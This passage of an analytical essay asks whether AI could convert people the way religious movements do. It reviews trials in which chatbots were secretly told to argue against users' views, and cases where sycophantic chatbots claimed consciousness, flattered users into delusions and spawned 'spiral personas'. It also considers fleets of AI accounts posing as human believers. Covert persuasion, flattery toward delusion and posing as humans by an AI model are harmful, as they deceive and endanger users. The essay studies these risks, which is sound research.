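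If the effects shrank by 60 percent every month, only about one part in 10,000 would remain after ten months. About a seventh actually remained, so most of the fading must happen early, and what is left of the effect must last much longer. This is only a rough guide, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different trials with different models. Religious movements lose members in much the same way, with many leaving soon after they join and a few staying for decades.

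Barnes suggested that an AI could repeatedly renew a belief before it faded. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 13 points and that 60 percent of the total shift fades before the next one. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. That would be a considerable change of opinion, but the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. If the conversations persuade mainly by presenting new facts, an AI might run out of good ones.

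### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in all these trials had agreed to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opening. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, with web search, voice and a phone version, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

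- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot, and in the final survey also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money or automation. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to wait for such a moment and slip in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation.

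The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks the share had reached only 60 percent, even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

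| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share taking the AI's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is so small that chance could nearly explain it, and chance could easily explain the single percentage point. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing over time.

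The comparison somewhat understates the covert chatbot's relative effect, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes. If 60 percent of that effect faded within a month, as in the earlier trials, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues also analyzed people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey. Among those the argument reached, the covert effect was also about 0.14 SD, well short of the open conversation's 0.36. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

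### Whether a chatbot's owner could do better

The AI may have had too few chances to persuade people, though that may not be the whole explanation. Two modest changes to the platform nearly doubled the share of people reached within three weeks, and a company that owned a popular chatbot could give the AI many more chances.

But a shortage of openings can't fully explain the small effect. By the researchers' estimate, the people the argument reached moved by only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet they moved no further. Both averages are low, and twenty such conversations might do more than two.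 Still, a passing remark seems to be a weak form of persuasion however often the AI repeats it. To get large effects, the company would probably have to let the chatbot argue at length, and users would notice.

Velez and colleagues think this would drive users away. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they did not send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks. The payments may have kept them using it, so we can learn little from this about customers who can easily switch to a rival.

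People can also be persuaded when they notice the attempt. Participants easily recognised the open conversation as an attempt to change their minds, and it moved them ten times as far as the covert one. In *Just the Facts*, a warning beforehand made no detectable difference. The main risk for a company that argues openly is therefore that people will leave or decline to talk. No trial has yet measured how many unpaid users would do so.

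A company might not need many users to accept an open invitation to talk. Suppose it invited every user to one conversation about basic income and one in ten accepted. If those people responded like the paid participants, the average effect across all users would be 0.036 SD, about the same as eight weeks of covert argument, and support for basic income would shift by about two percentage points. But those who accepted might be harder to persuade, since people who like talking about politics tend to have firmer opinions.

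Starting a political conversation seems to be harder than keeping it going. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would have been paid even if they had stopped after two exchanges, but they averaged seven. In ordinary use, elections seldom come up. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. Only 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss the elections about once in 20 weeks. Politics, policy and social issues of every kind came up in 5.75 percent. A missionary AI would need openings to discuss how to live, which could be more or less common than openings to discuss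 politics.

The evidence so far contradicts Mercier on one point, since ten or fifteen minutes of conversation with a stranger, even an AI, can change opinions a good deal. But it supports him on another, since most people don't spend their time with chatbots on such questions, and an AI that hid its purpose could do little to change that.

### From a changed rating to a changed life

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) complain that trials like these measure too narrow an outcome. They reread the transcripts of an influential debunking experiment from 2024, focusing on people the AI had failed to persuade. Some thought the AI was naive for trusting official sources. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may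 strengthen such people's beliefs, which an average would hide. They want researchers to follow people for longer, interview them, and find out beforehand what each person thinks an AI is.

Newer trials have addressed part of this criticism by following people for ten months and by counting signatures and donations. But they still look at one opinion or one small action at a time. Conversion replaces a person's whole worldview, so it matters whether a change in one belief spreads to others.

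In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran debunking conversations in the days after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief that a conspiracy lay behind the event fell by about seven points each time. Two months after the first shooting, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had been through the debunking were less likely than the others to think the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden.

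In a follow-up a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had made no difference to what people believed about a new shooting, at a church in Michigan, though it had lowered their general belief in conspiracies by about three points. It also had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low. Changing one belief may therefore affect others a little, but not nearly enough to change someone's worldview.

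What people gave up in the trials also fell far short of conversion. Members of the Divine Precepts typically gave up their wages and spare time, while trial participants gave up a quarter of an hour, for which they were paid, and at most a bonus of a few pounds. The closest anyone came to joining a movement was agreeing to receive its emails.

To close the gap, researchers would need a harmless but demanding cause, such as a charity that wants people to volunteer every week. A chatbot company could randomly divide consenting users into three groups. One would use the chatbot as usual, one would get an open invitation from it each week to talk about the charity, and one would get the same invitation from a human volunteer. Nobody would be paid to accept. After two years, the charity would count how many people in each group were regularly giving time or money, and the company would count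 how many had stopped using the chatbot. Interviewers could also ask a sample of people to explain unrelated news and note whether they kept bringing the cause into their explanations, as Snow and Machalek would expect of converts.

Such a trial would have to be very large, because total converts are rare. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would have become a regular volunteer anyway, and that the AI raised this to two. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, more than seven times as many as Velez and colleagues had in their whole experiment.

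## Whether an AI can supply the personal tie

In most trials of AI persuasion, people talked for about 15 minutes with an AI they had no relationship with, whereas Miss Lee moved in among her first followers and saw them every day. If converts need a bond with someone in the movement, an AI could be very good at changing strangers' opinions and still convert hardly anyone, unless people can become attached to it. Many people are now attached to chatbots, and in 2025 thousands of these people took up something like a religion.

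### Company, comfort and delusion

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for company vary widely, mainly because the survey questions differ. The first two rows below are Pew Research Center figures that the religion scholar Shipley (2026) cites in *The Guru in Your Pocket*. The last row comes from RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), and Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the others in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

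| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | About 10% |
| American adults under 30, 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| American adults | Having used AI for social companionship | 16% |
| American adults | Using chatbots for mental health | 24% |
| British adults | Using AI for "emotional purposes" each week | 8% |
| American teenagers | Using generative AI for emotional support | 13% |
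| American teenagers | Regularly using AI for companionship | 52% |
| Teenagers | Ever having used an AI companion | 72% |

The figures for teenagers range from 13 to 72 percent. Evidently, many more teenagers try an AI companion or chat with one for fun than go to one for comfort.

AI companies can count conversations instead of asking people. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. A few people probably account for many of these conversations. The labour argument depends on people confiding in an AI for hours. Some people do this, but they seem to be a minority of users, and a person can confide in a chatbot without adopting a new view of the world from it.

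A much smaller number lose touch with reality. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 70,000 in every 100 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis (Michigan Public, 2026). Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot, but the estimate doesn't show how many. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left someone confident of an outlandish belief.

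### Twenty thousand messages each

Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs averaged more than 20,000 messages each. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

All 19 people wrote to the chatbot as a friend and treated it as conscious, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot wrote that it had feelings or implied that it was conscious. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

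After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long as after other messages. The bond may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become more affectionate. Moore and colleagues also looked only at people who had come to harm, so they can't tell how often a close bond with a chatbot ends in delusion. To find out, they would also need logs from equally devoted users who came to no harm. Lofland and Stark had the same trouble with people who spent time around the Divine Precepts and never joined.

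Unlike Miss Lee, who defended her doctrine when Lester found faults in it, the chatbots mostly went along with the user. They attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models such conversations mathematically and finds that even a perfectly rational user can end up deluded.

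An example shows how this could happen even if everything the chatbot writes is true. Suppose that ten facts bear on a user's theory, five for it and five against, and that each fact either doubles or halves the odds that the theory is true. An undecided person who hears all ten will still be undecided. If the chatbot passes on only the five favourable facts, and the user thinks it is choosing them impartially, the odds rise to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent.

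Agreement of this kind tends to give each user a private doctrine. About half of the people Moore and colleagues studied had their own pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Private doctrines can't be the basis of a movement, because its members have to believe roughly the same thing.

### Spiral personas

In 2025, however, many chatbot users arrived at similar beliefs. The software engineer Adele Lopez noticed this while looking into reports of psychosis linked to AI. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes going through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. Many users reported having "awakened" a chatbot, which had taken on a lasting character and wrote repeatedly about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Lopez called these characters *spiral personas* and the quasi-religious ideas around them *spiralism*.

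Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, then a few, then a surge from the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released that model in May 2024. Lopez mainly suspected an update to the model on 27 March. The surge seemed to come too early for the other two possible causes to explain it. These were a feature introduced on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past conversations and a notoriously flattering version released at the end of that month.

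A typical user awakened a persona in April and introduced it on Reddit in May, usually with a long manifesto the AI had written. The user then gradually stopped posting about earlier interests. By June the user and the persona were calling themselves a "dyad" and had a project, such as a forum, a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July some users were posting only the AI's text. The relationship often became romantic, though people who used AI for romantic role-play did not seem especially susceptible. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But Lopez had no comparison group, and many people interested in mysticism use chatbots without awakening a persona.

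Users spread the personas by sharing short texts that tended to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also saved descriptions of their own chatbot's persona so they could continue it in another company's model.

People who ran forums and wrote daily on a persona's behalf gave it their time and labour, so they count as total converts. Public posts rarely show what else in their lives changed.

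*Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. The Unification Church probably never had that many members in the West. But the count can't be turned into a conversion rate, because nobody knows how many people had the kind of conversation that produced a persona, or how many of them took no interest when one appeared. Lopez could find only people who posted, and some may have posted under several names. Ten thousand cases would be one for every 100,000 of a billion AI users, most of whom presumably never met a spiral persona.

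### What was spreading

Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* brought the believers wider attention. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, Lopez rejected the word "cult" on the grounds that the AI systems were not acting together and that people were organising themselves around their conversations with the chatbots. Nobody had the authority to settle the doctrine, as Miss Lee had.

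Lopez compared the harmful personas to parasites. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas takes up the comparison but argues that the parasite that reproduces is a pattern of ideas, not the persona. The pattern can live in both people and AI models, and the persona is a symptom of it. In his view, a persona could therefore be benign while the pattern behind it harmed people.

Parasites that spread through close, lasting contact tend to do less damage because they depend on their hosts staying well. Douglas predicts that private AI companions will likewise be less harmful than personas whose users evangelise online. Patterns that spread through the training text of later models could be the most harmful, since they need a user only long enough to upload a manifesto.

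Douglas also expected distinct varieties to appear, and said it would count against the theory if everything still looked alike in late 2026. In September 2026, Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* still described spiralism much as Lopez had. That counts slightly against the prediction, but Brinsa relies largely on Lopez's findings. Douglas had also said that varieties would take longer to appear if few people were affected.

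A simpler explanation for why the personas sounded alike is that the chatbots were probably copying cultish language from their training text, according to Gizmodo. A reader of Douglas's essay similarly argued that vaguely spiritual writing is common in that text and holds some people's attention, so a model trained to keep users engaged would learn to produce it. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) adds that the models had learned from much the same text, and that users kept posting the results where other people and later models would find them. It proposes asking neutral questions of models from before the boom to see whether the same language appears.

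If the shared training text is the explanation, people who had never been in touch could reach the same doctrine by using the same model. The network limit would hardly apply to them, since the model would serve as the missionary in every conversation.

The believers themselves seem to have recruited few people. Brinsa, drawing on a report in The Verge, notes that many believers' accounts got little or no response, and that some believers seemed to be writing more for future AI models than for people. This suggests that each believer recruited fewer than one other person on average, and that GPT-4o converted most of them directly. Some recruiting did work, though. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun the conversation with one of the shared texts.

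One reader objected that Lopez had described the believers as hosts and barely asked what they believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and needs help has an ordinary reason to speak up for it. Lopez replied that people did act from altruism and curiosity, but also from an inflated sense of their own importance that the AI had encouraged. In The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, similarly says that the bond starts when the chatbot convinces the user that it is conscious and the user feels special for discovering this.

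Members of the Unification Church lavished affection on newcomers. The spiralists apparently received some affection too, but they also believed they had someone to rescue. That may be a stronger reason to act than enjoyable company.

### When the friend disappears

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Paying users protested, and within days OpenAI restored their access. It removed the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. These removals come closest to testing what happens to such believers when they lose the AI they are attached to.

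Lopez saw the phenomenon fade noticeably from August. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Others returned to writing about their old interests, increasingly in their own words. Some had recovered earlier, most often because the persona had told too blatant a lie. Lopez thought the model's removal was the likely cause, but the model was back within days, so its absence can't explain a lasting decline. Users suspected that the restored version was weaker. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation turned emotional. It may also have been a passing fashion.

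The protest against retiring GPT-4o lasted for months. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's final retirement and then gradually declined. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, the most common reason. Only about 2 percent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had a companion called Rui and felt that on any other model "he's not Rui".

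Wu sorted the posts into eight themes, none of them religious, so the campaign is better evidence about attachment than about conversion. But it resembles a scenario Barnes imagined in 2021, in which people defend a chatbot politically because they feel it is a friend. These users had also found each other. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes "a global coalition of AI users and developers". According to Fortune (2026), supporters sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in February 2026, and Altman said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

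The campaign to keep GPT-4o succeeded in August but failed in February. PC Mag's *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* quotes OpenAI's calculation that by then only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. People on the free service could not choose it, so the figure understates how many would have liked to. Still, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and most of its users seem to have moved on when the default changed. OpenAI (2026) explained the August reprieve partly by saying that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and other uses to a new model.

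Something similar happened in China on 15 July 2026, when new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect and at least two major platforms removed the companions that users had designed. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") (姜, 2026) describes users who tried to export more than a million characters of conversation so that they could recreate their companion elsewhere. Others gave up because they thought a copy would never be the same. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had told nobody about her companion. After it disappeared, she read their old messages at night until she fell asleep.

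*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when a company updated the personality of their AI companion.

When each member's only tie is to the same company's chatbot, one decision by the company or a regulator can cut all the ties on the same day. A church that loses a popular pastor, by contrast, still has the ties among its members. An operator who wanted to keep converts could avoid this risk by running its own model and not changing it. It would then have to give up improvements, or update the model and hope that believers accepted the new version as the same friend.

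### Listening and being liked

People can find chatbots good company. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their charity experiment to rate whoever they had talked to, they rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable than the professional canvassers.

Being liked seems to have done little to change opinions, though. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, people rated it 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, yet it persuaded them less. Their ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

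The human persuaders' own reports also support this. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and attentive listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. Since the persuaders chose their own approach, those who relied less on facts may just have been weaker at arguing. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

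All the pairs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers. Fifteen minutes of attentive listening doesn't make someone a friend, and they note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Their results are a reason to doubt that an AI could convert a stranger to a new faith by winning their affection, but a poor guide to what it could do with someone who had confided in it every night for a year.

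Researchers could test this by recruiting people who already have an AI companion and randomly assigning them to hear the same argument from that companion or from an unfamiliar chatbot. If the companion was no more persuasive, the bond would matter less than the sociology of conversion suggests. To be ethical, the experiment would have to use a harmless subject and tell people in advance that their companion might argue for a position.

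### A congregation of machines

A private AI companion has no group around it, and Burtell and Woodside wondered whether anyone feels pressure to conform when talking to a machine alone. Someone could try to create that pressure by running a forum full of AI accounts that pose as fellow believers, welcome newcomers and agree with each other. AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of covert influence operations that use it to hold conversations with the public.

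Some spiralist forums came close to this by accident. In the summer of 2025, Lopez found long exchanges between two AI personas whose users apparently did little more than pass the text along. A newcomer would have seen a lively community of believers, although AI had written much of the conversation.

People who only pretend to believe can sustain a real believer's faith, at least for a while, as Festinger's observers did for the leader of the Chicago flying-saucer group. But she met them in her own living room and had no reason to suspect them. Forum users increasingly have reason to wonder whether the others are human, and someone who discovered that their whole congregation was artificial might lose their faith as well as their friends.

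People may also agree in front of a group only to avoid trouble, and those who do aren't even verbal converts. A good experiment would therefore compare one AI with several that made the same arguments, and tell only some participants that they were talking to machines. It would ask everyone for their opinion twice, in front of the group and in private a month later. If the group of AIs changed only what people said in front of it, it would have produced compliance without converting anyone.

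A congregation of AI accounts would also struggle to get converts to act on their beliefs. The accounts could set tasks and praise people for doing them, but they would have to make excuses whenever a convert suggested meeting in person.

### Which parts of a tie an AI can supply

A human tie does several things for a movement, and the evidence on AI differs for each.

| What a tie does | Whether an AI can do it |
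|---|---|
| Brings the movement to a person's attention | Yes, among people who already use it, though ordinary conversation offers few openings |
| Makes the message credible | Partly. People often accept its claims, but nobody has measured how much a long bond adds |
| Provides enjoyable company | Yes, for a minority of users |
| Shows what the belief does to a life | No, except by pointing to human converts |
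| Makes disagreement costly | Doubtful. Some people dread losing a companion, but most chatbots give way when a user disagrees |
| Gives converts a shared life and work | Only by introducing them to other people |

The functions an AI performs worst are mostly the ones that turn a verbal convert into a total one. The spiralists are a partial exception, since some worked hard for a cause after bonding with a chatbot. But they also set up forums and looked for each other, so it is unclear how long they would have kept working alone.

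A private bond could also make converts worse recruiters. Cheng Yu's friends did not know her companion existed, so they could not have picked up any enthusiasm for it from her. Rolling Stone notes that many accounts of chatbot delusions concern people who became isolated from friends and family as their obsession grew. Hare Krishna had similar difficulty recruiting after its members cut their outside ties.

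The earlier model of an AI recruiter shows roughly how large this effect could be. In that model, 1 percent of the unconverted joined each year, 10 percent of converts left, and each convert could bring in 0.8 others. The movement reached about 21 percent of the population. If isolation cuts the 0.8 to 0.2, the movement ends up with 11 percent.

Isolated converts might also stay longer, because fewer people would be there to persuade them to leave. If that halved the yearly losses to 5 percent, the movement would reach about 17 percent even if converts recruited no one. The movement would stay at that size only while the companion remained available and its users still recognised it as the same friend.

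## How many people would have to be moved to cause a catastrophe

According to the leverage argument, a persuasive AI could do great harm while converting hardly anyone. Whether that is right depends on how many people the harm requires and how much each must do. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills thousands of people or ends democracy in a large country. A persuader could try to cause one by tipping a close vote, bringing a few percent of the population onto the streets, or converting a small group who are willing to kill.

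### Tipping a close vote

To reverse a vote between two options, a persuader has to get voters equal to just over half the winning margin to switch sides. In 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, so about 635,000 Leave voters could have changed the result by voting Remain. In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so 269 of his voters there could have changed the result by voting for Al Gore.

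In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument about basic income moved about 1 percent of people to the other side. If a chatbot had had the same effect on every Leave voter, 174,000 would have switched, too few to change the result. The margin of error on that 1 percent runs from slightly below zero to 3.7 percent, and the result would have flipped, narrowly, only at the top of that range. In Florida, 1 percent of Bush's voters was about 29,000 people, a hundred times as many as were needed to change the result there.

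The single open conversation about basic income moved 21 percent of participants. At that rate, about three million Leave voters would have had to talk to the AI the day before the referendum to reverse the result, or about 7.5 million a month earlier if 60 percent of the effect had faded by polling day. All these figures underestimate how many people the AI would need to talk to, because basic income was an easy subject on which to change minds.

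A chatbot can also give a slanted answer when a user raises a subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly slanted in favour of it. These people became 0.168 standard deviations (SDs) more favourable to social media than people who got a balanced account, and 0.101 SD of the difference remained three weeks later. That is about half the immediate effect of the open conversation about basic income, and five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks. A chatbot could slant its answers in the same way when voters ask it how to vote, though few seem to ask.

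The network limit and the ceiling hardly protect a close vote, because the AI needs to persuade only a small share of voters and doesn't have to convert them. Attrition matters only if it happens before polling day. The main obstacle is exposing voters to the AI, which costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each American voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. Persuading 635,000 voters would therefore cost $30 to $47 million by chatbot and about $63 million by ordinary methods. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and it noted that campaigns could expand ordinary advertising much more easily than chatbot persuasion.

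Even if money can already buy so many votes, campaigns don't buy every close election, partly because their opponents advertise too. Rival AIs would also cancel much of each other's effect, but only if they reached similar numbers of people. If two equally persuasive chatbots had 60 and 40 percent of voters as users, and each moved 2 percent of its users toward its own side, the larger one's side would gain a net 0.4 percent of all voters. That is too few to have changed the British result, but many times the number needed to change Florida's.

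A changed election result is rarely a catastrophe in itself, but it could become one if the winner dismantled democracy. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became less democratic. Nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule, although most countries where democracy broke down in recent decades later recovered. So even if a persuader tipped an election, whether catastrophe followed would depend on what the winner wanted and on whether courts, officials and voters resisted.

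### A few percent on the streets

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth worked with Maria Stephan to compile a list of 323 attempts to overthrow oppressive regimes between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants. They counted an attempt as successful only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth later reported that governments had almost always given way when 3.5 percent of the population took part in a peak event.

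Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5 percent figure a tendency and not a law, though some activists now treat it as a golden rule. A movement in Bahrain drew more than 6 percent of the population and still failed, while most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent. The success rate has also fallen, from 65 percent of campaigns in the 1990s to less than 34 percent since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine.

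An AI probably could not get the same results just by producing a crowd of the right size. In a passage quoted by Commons Library, Chenoweth writes that the people on the streets usually have much broader public support. People may also join more readily when a government already looks weak, in which case a large crowd is partly a sign that the government is about to fall. The campaigns on the list opposed oppressive governments, so they are a poor guide to how many people it would take to destroy a democracy.

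In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is nearly 12 million people. If they all had to be total converts, and the AI converted 4 percent of the people it reached, as the London workshops did, it would have to reach about 300 million people, which is most of the country. If 30 percent of converts left each year, keeping the number at 12 million would take about 3.6 million new converts a year, more than nine times as many as the Latter-day Saints baptised worldwide in their record year.

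But a person can go on a march without being fully converted. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. An AI that took up a popular grievance could start with millions of such people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main difficulty may be getting people to engage with the AI at all. They also don't know whether their results extend to actions more demanding than signing a petition.

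A movement also needs people in positions of power to stop cooperating with the government, and personal ties matter a great deal here. When Serbians converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević resign, police ignored an order to fire on them. Chenoweth recounts that some officers later explained they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd, and an AI has no personal ties of this kind.

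The same need for cooperation protects a society from a leader whom an AI has won over, because other people must carry out the leader's orders. This protection has weakened in some countries, where rulers now purge officers whose loyalty they doubt or, as in Bahrain, have brought in troops from Saudi Arabia. Governments that replaced police and clerks with machines would need even fewer people to obey them.

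### When a quarter of a group won't budge

A minority can also change how everyone else behaves without overthrowing anybody. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers randomly paired the members of a group, and both partners typed a name for a face on the screen. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

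In five groups, the confederates made up 21 percent or less of the members. Other members occasionally tried the new name but went back to the old one, and by the last round only about 6 percent were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

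Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be the threshold everywhere. Their participants had no reason to care which name won, whereas people care a good deal about their religion or their country. The researchers' mathematical model suggests that a bias toward the old convention would raise the threshold only slightly, but they didn't test this on people. The experiment also measured compliance rather than belief, since participants used whichever name they expected to earn them money.

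That makes the result more worrying in one respect. The confederates had their effect by turning up in a quarter of people's encounters, and AI accounts can do that online without converting anyone. In a forum with 3,000 regular human users, 1,000 AI accounts would make up a quarter of the total. Centola and colleagues mention research on a similar practice in China, where the government reportedly rewards people for posing as ordinary users and steering discussions. None of the three limits prevents an operator from doing this. But the operator would gain control only over what people write in one forum, which is far from a catastrophe.

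### Aum Shinrikyō

Aum Shinrikyō began in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga group with 15 followers. Its leader, Shōkō Asahara, came to expect a final war between good and evil. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. The group's attack in Matsumoto the year before had killed eight.

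Aum Shinrikyo was small, and few of its members took part in its crimes. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) estimates its worldwide membership. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* and DW give slightly different membership figures for Japan, and Nippon.com's *Aum Shinrikyō* counts the convictions.

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Members worldwide | 20,000 to 40,000 |
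| Members in Japan | 10,000 to 11,400 |
| Members who had left their families to live as monastics, 1995 | About 1,100 |
| Members convicted of crimes | 190 |
| Members sentenced to death | 13 |

The 190 were fewer than 2 percent of the Japanese members and about one in every 660,000 people in Japan. Even some senior members seem not to have known the extent of the weapons work. Any limit on how many people can be converted is very unlikely to be low enough to rule out a group this small.

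Winning few converts may even have made Aum more dangerous. Asahara at first taught that the movement could avert disaster if enough people became enlightened, but most young Japanese did not want to fast, endure beatings and give up their families. In February 1990 he and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. Within weeks the group had begun trying to make weapons, and that April Asahara declared that only his followers would survive the coming apocalypse. The World Religions and Spirituality Project cites the failure to win members as one factor in the movement's turn against the world. This is a single case, but it suggests that a movement can still harm people it fails to persuade.

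Several things kept the death toll down. According to Olson, most of Aum's scientists were young and inexperienced, and the group tried and failed to hire foreign specialists. Its biological attacks are not known to have injured anyone. Days before the subway attack, a member assigned to help with a different attack secretly made it harmless. Then the police closed in, and Asahara ordered the subway attack in a hurry. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025) notes that even wealthy and organised groups fail with such weapons, and cites an estimate that only 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks have been biological. An AI that could supply the missing expertise would remove one of these safeguards, but a frightened or decent member could still refuse to take part.

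### Whether small groups get caught

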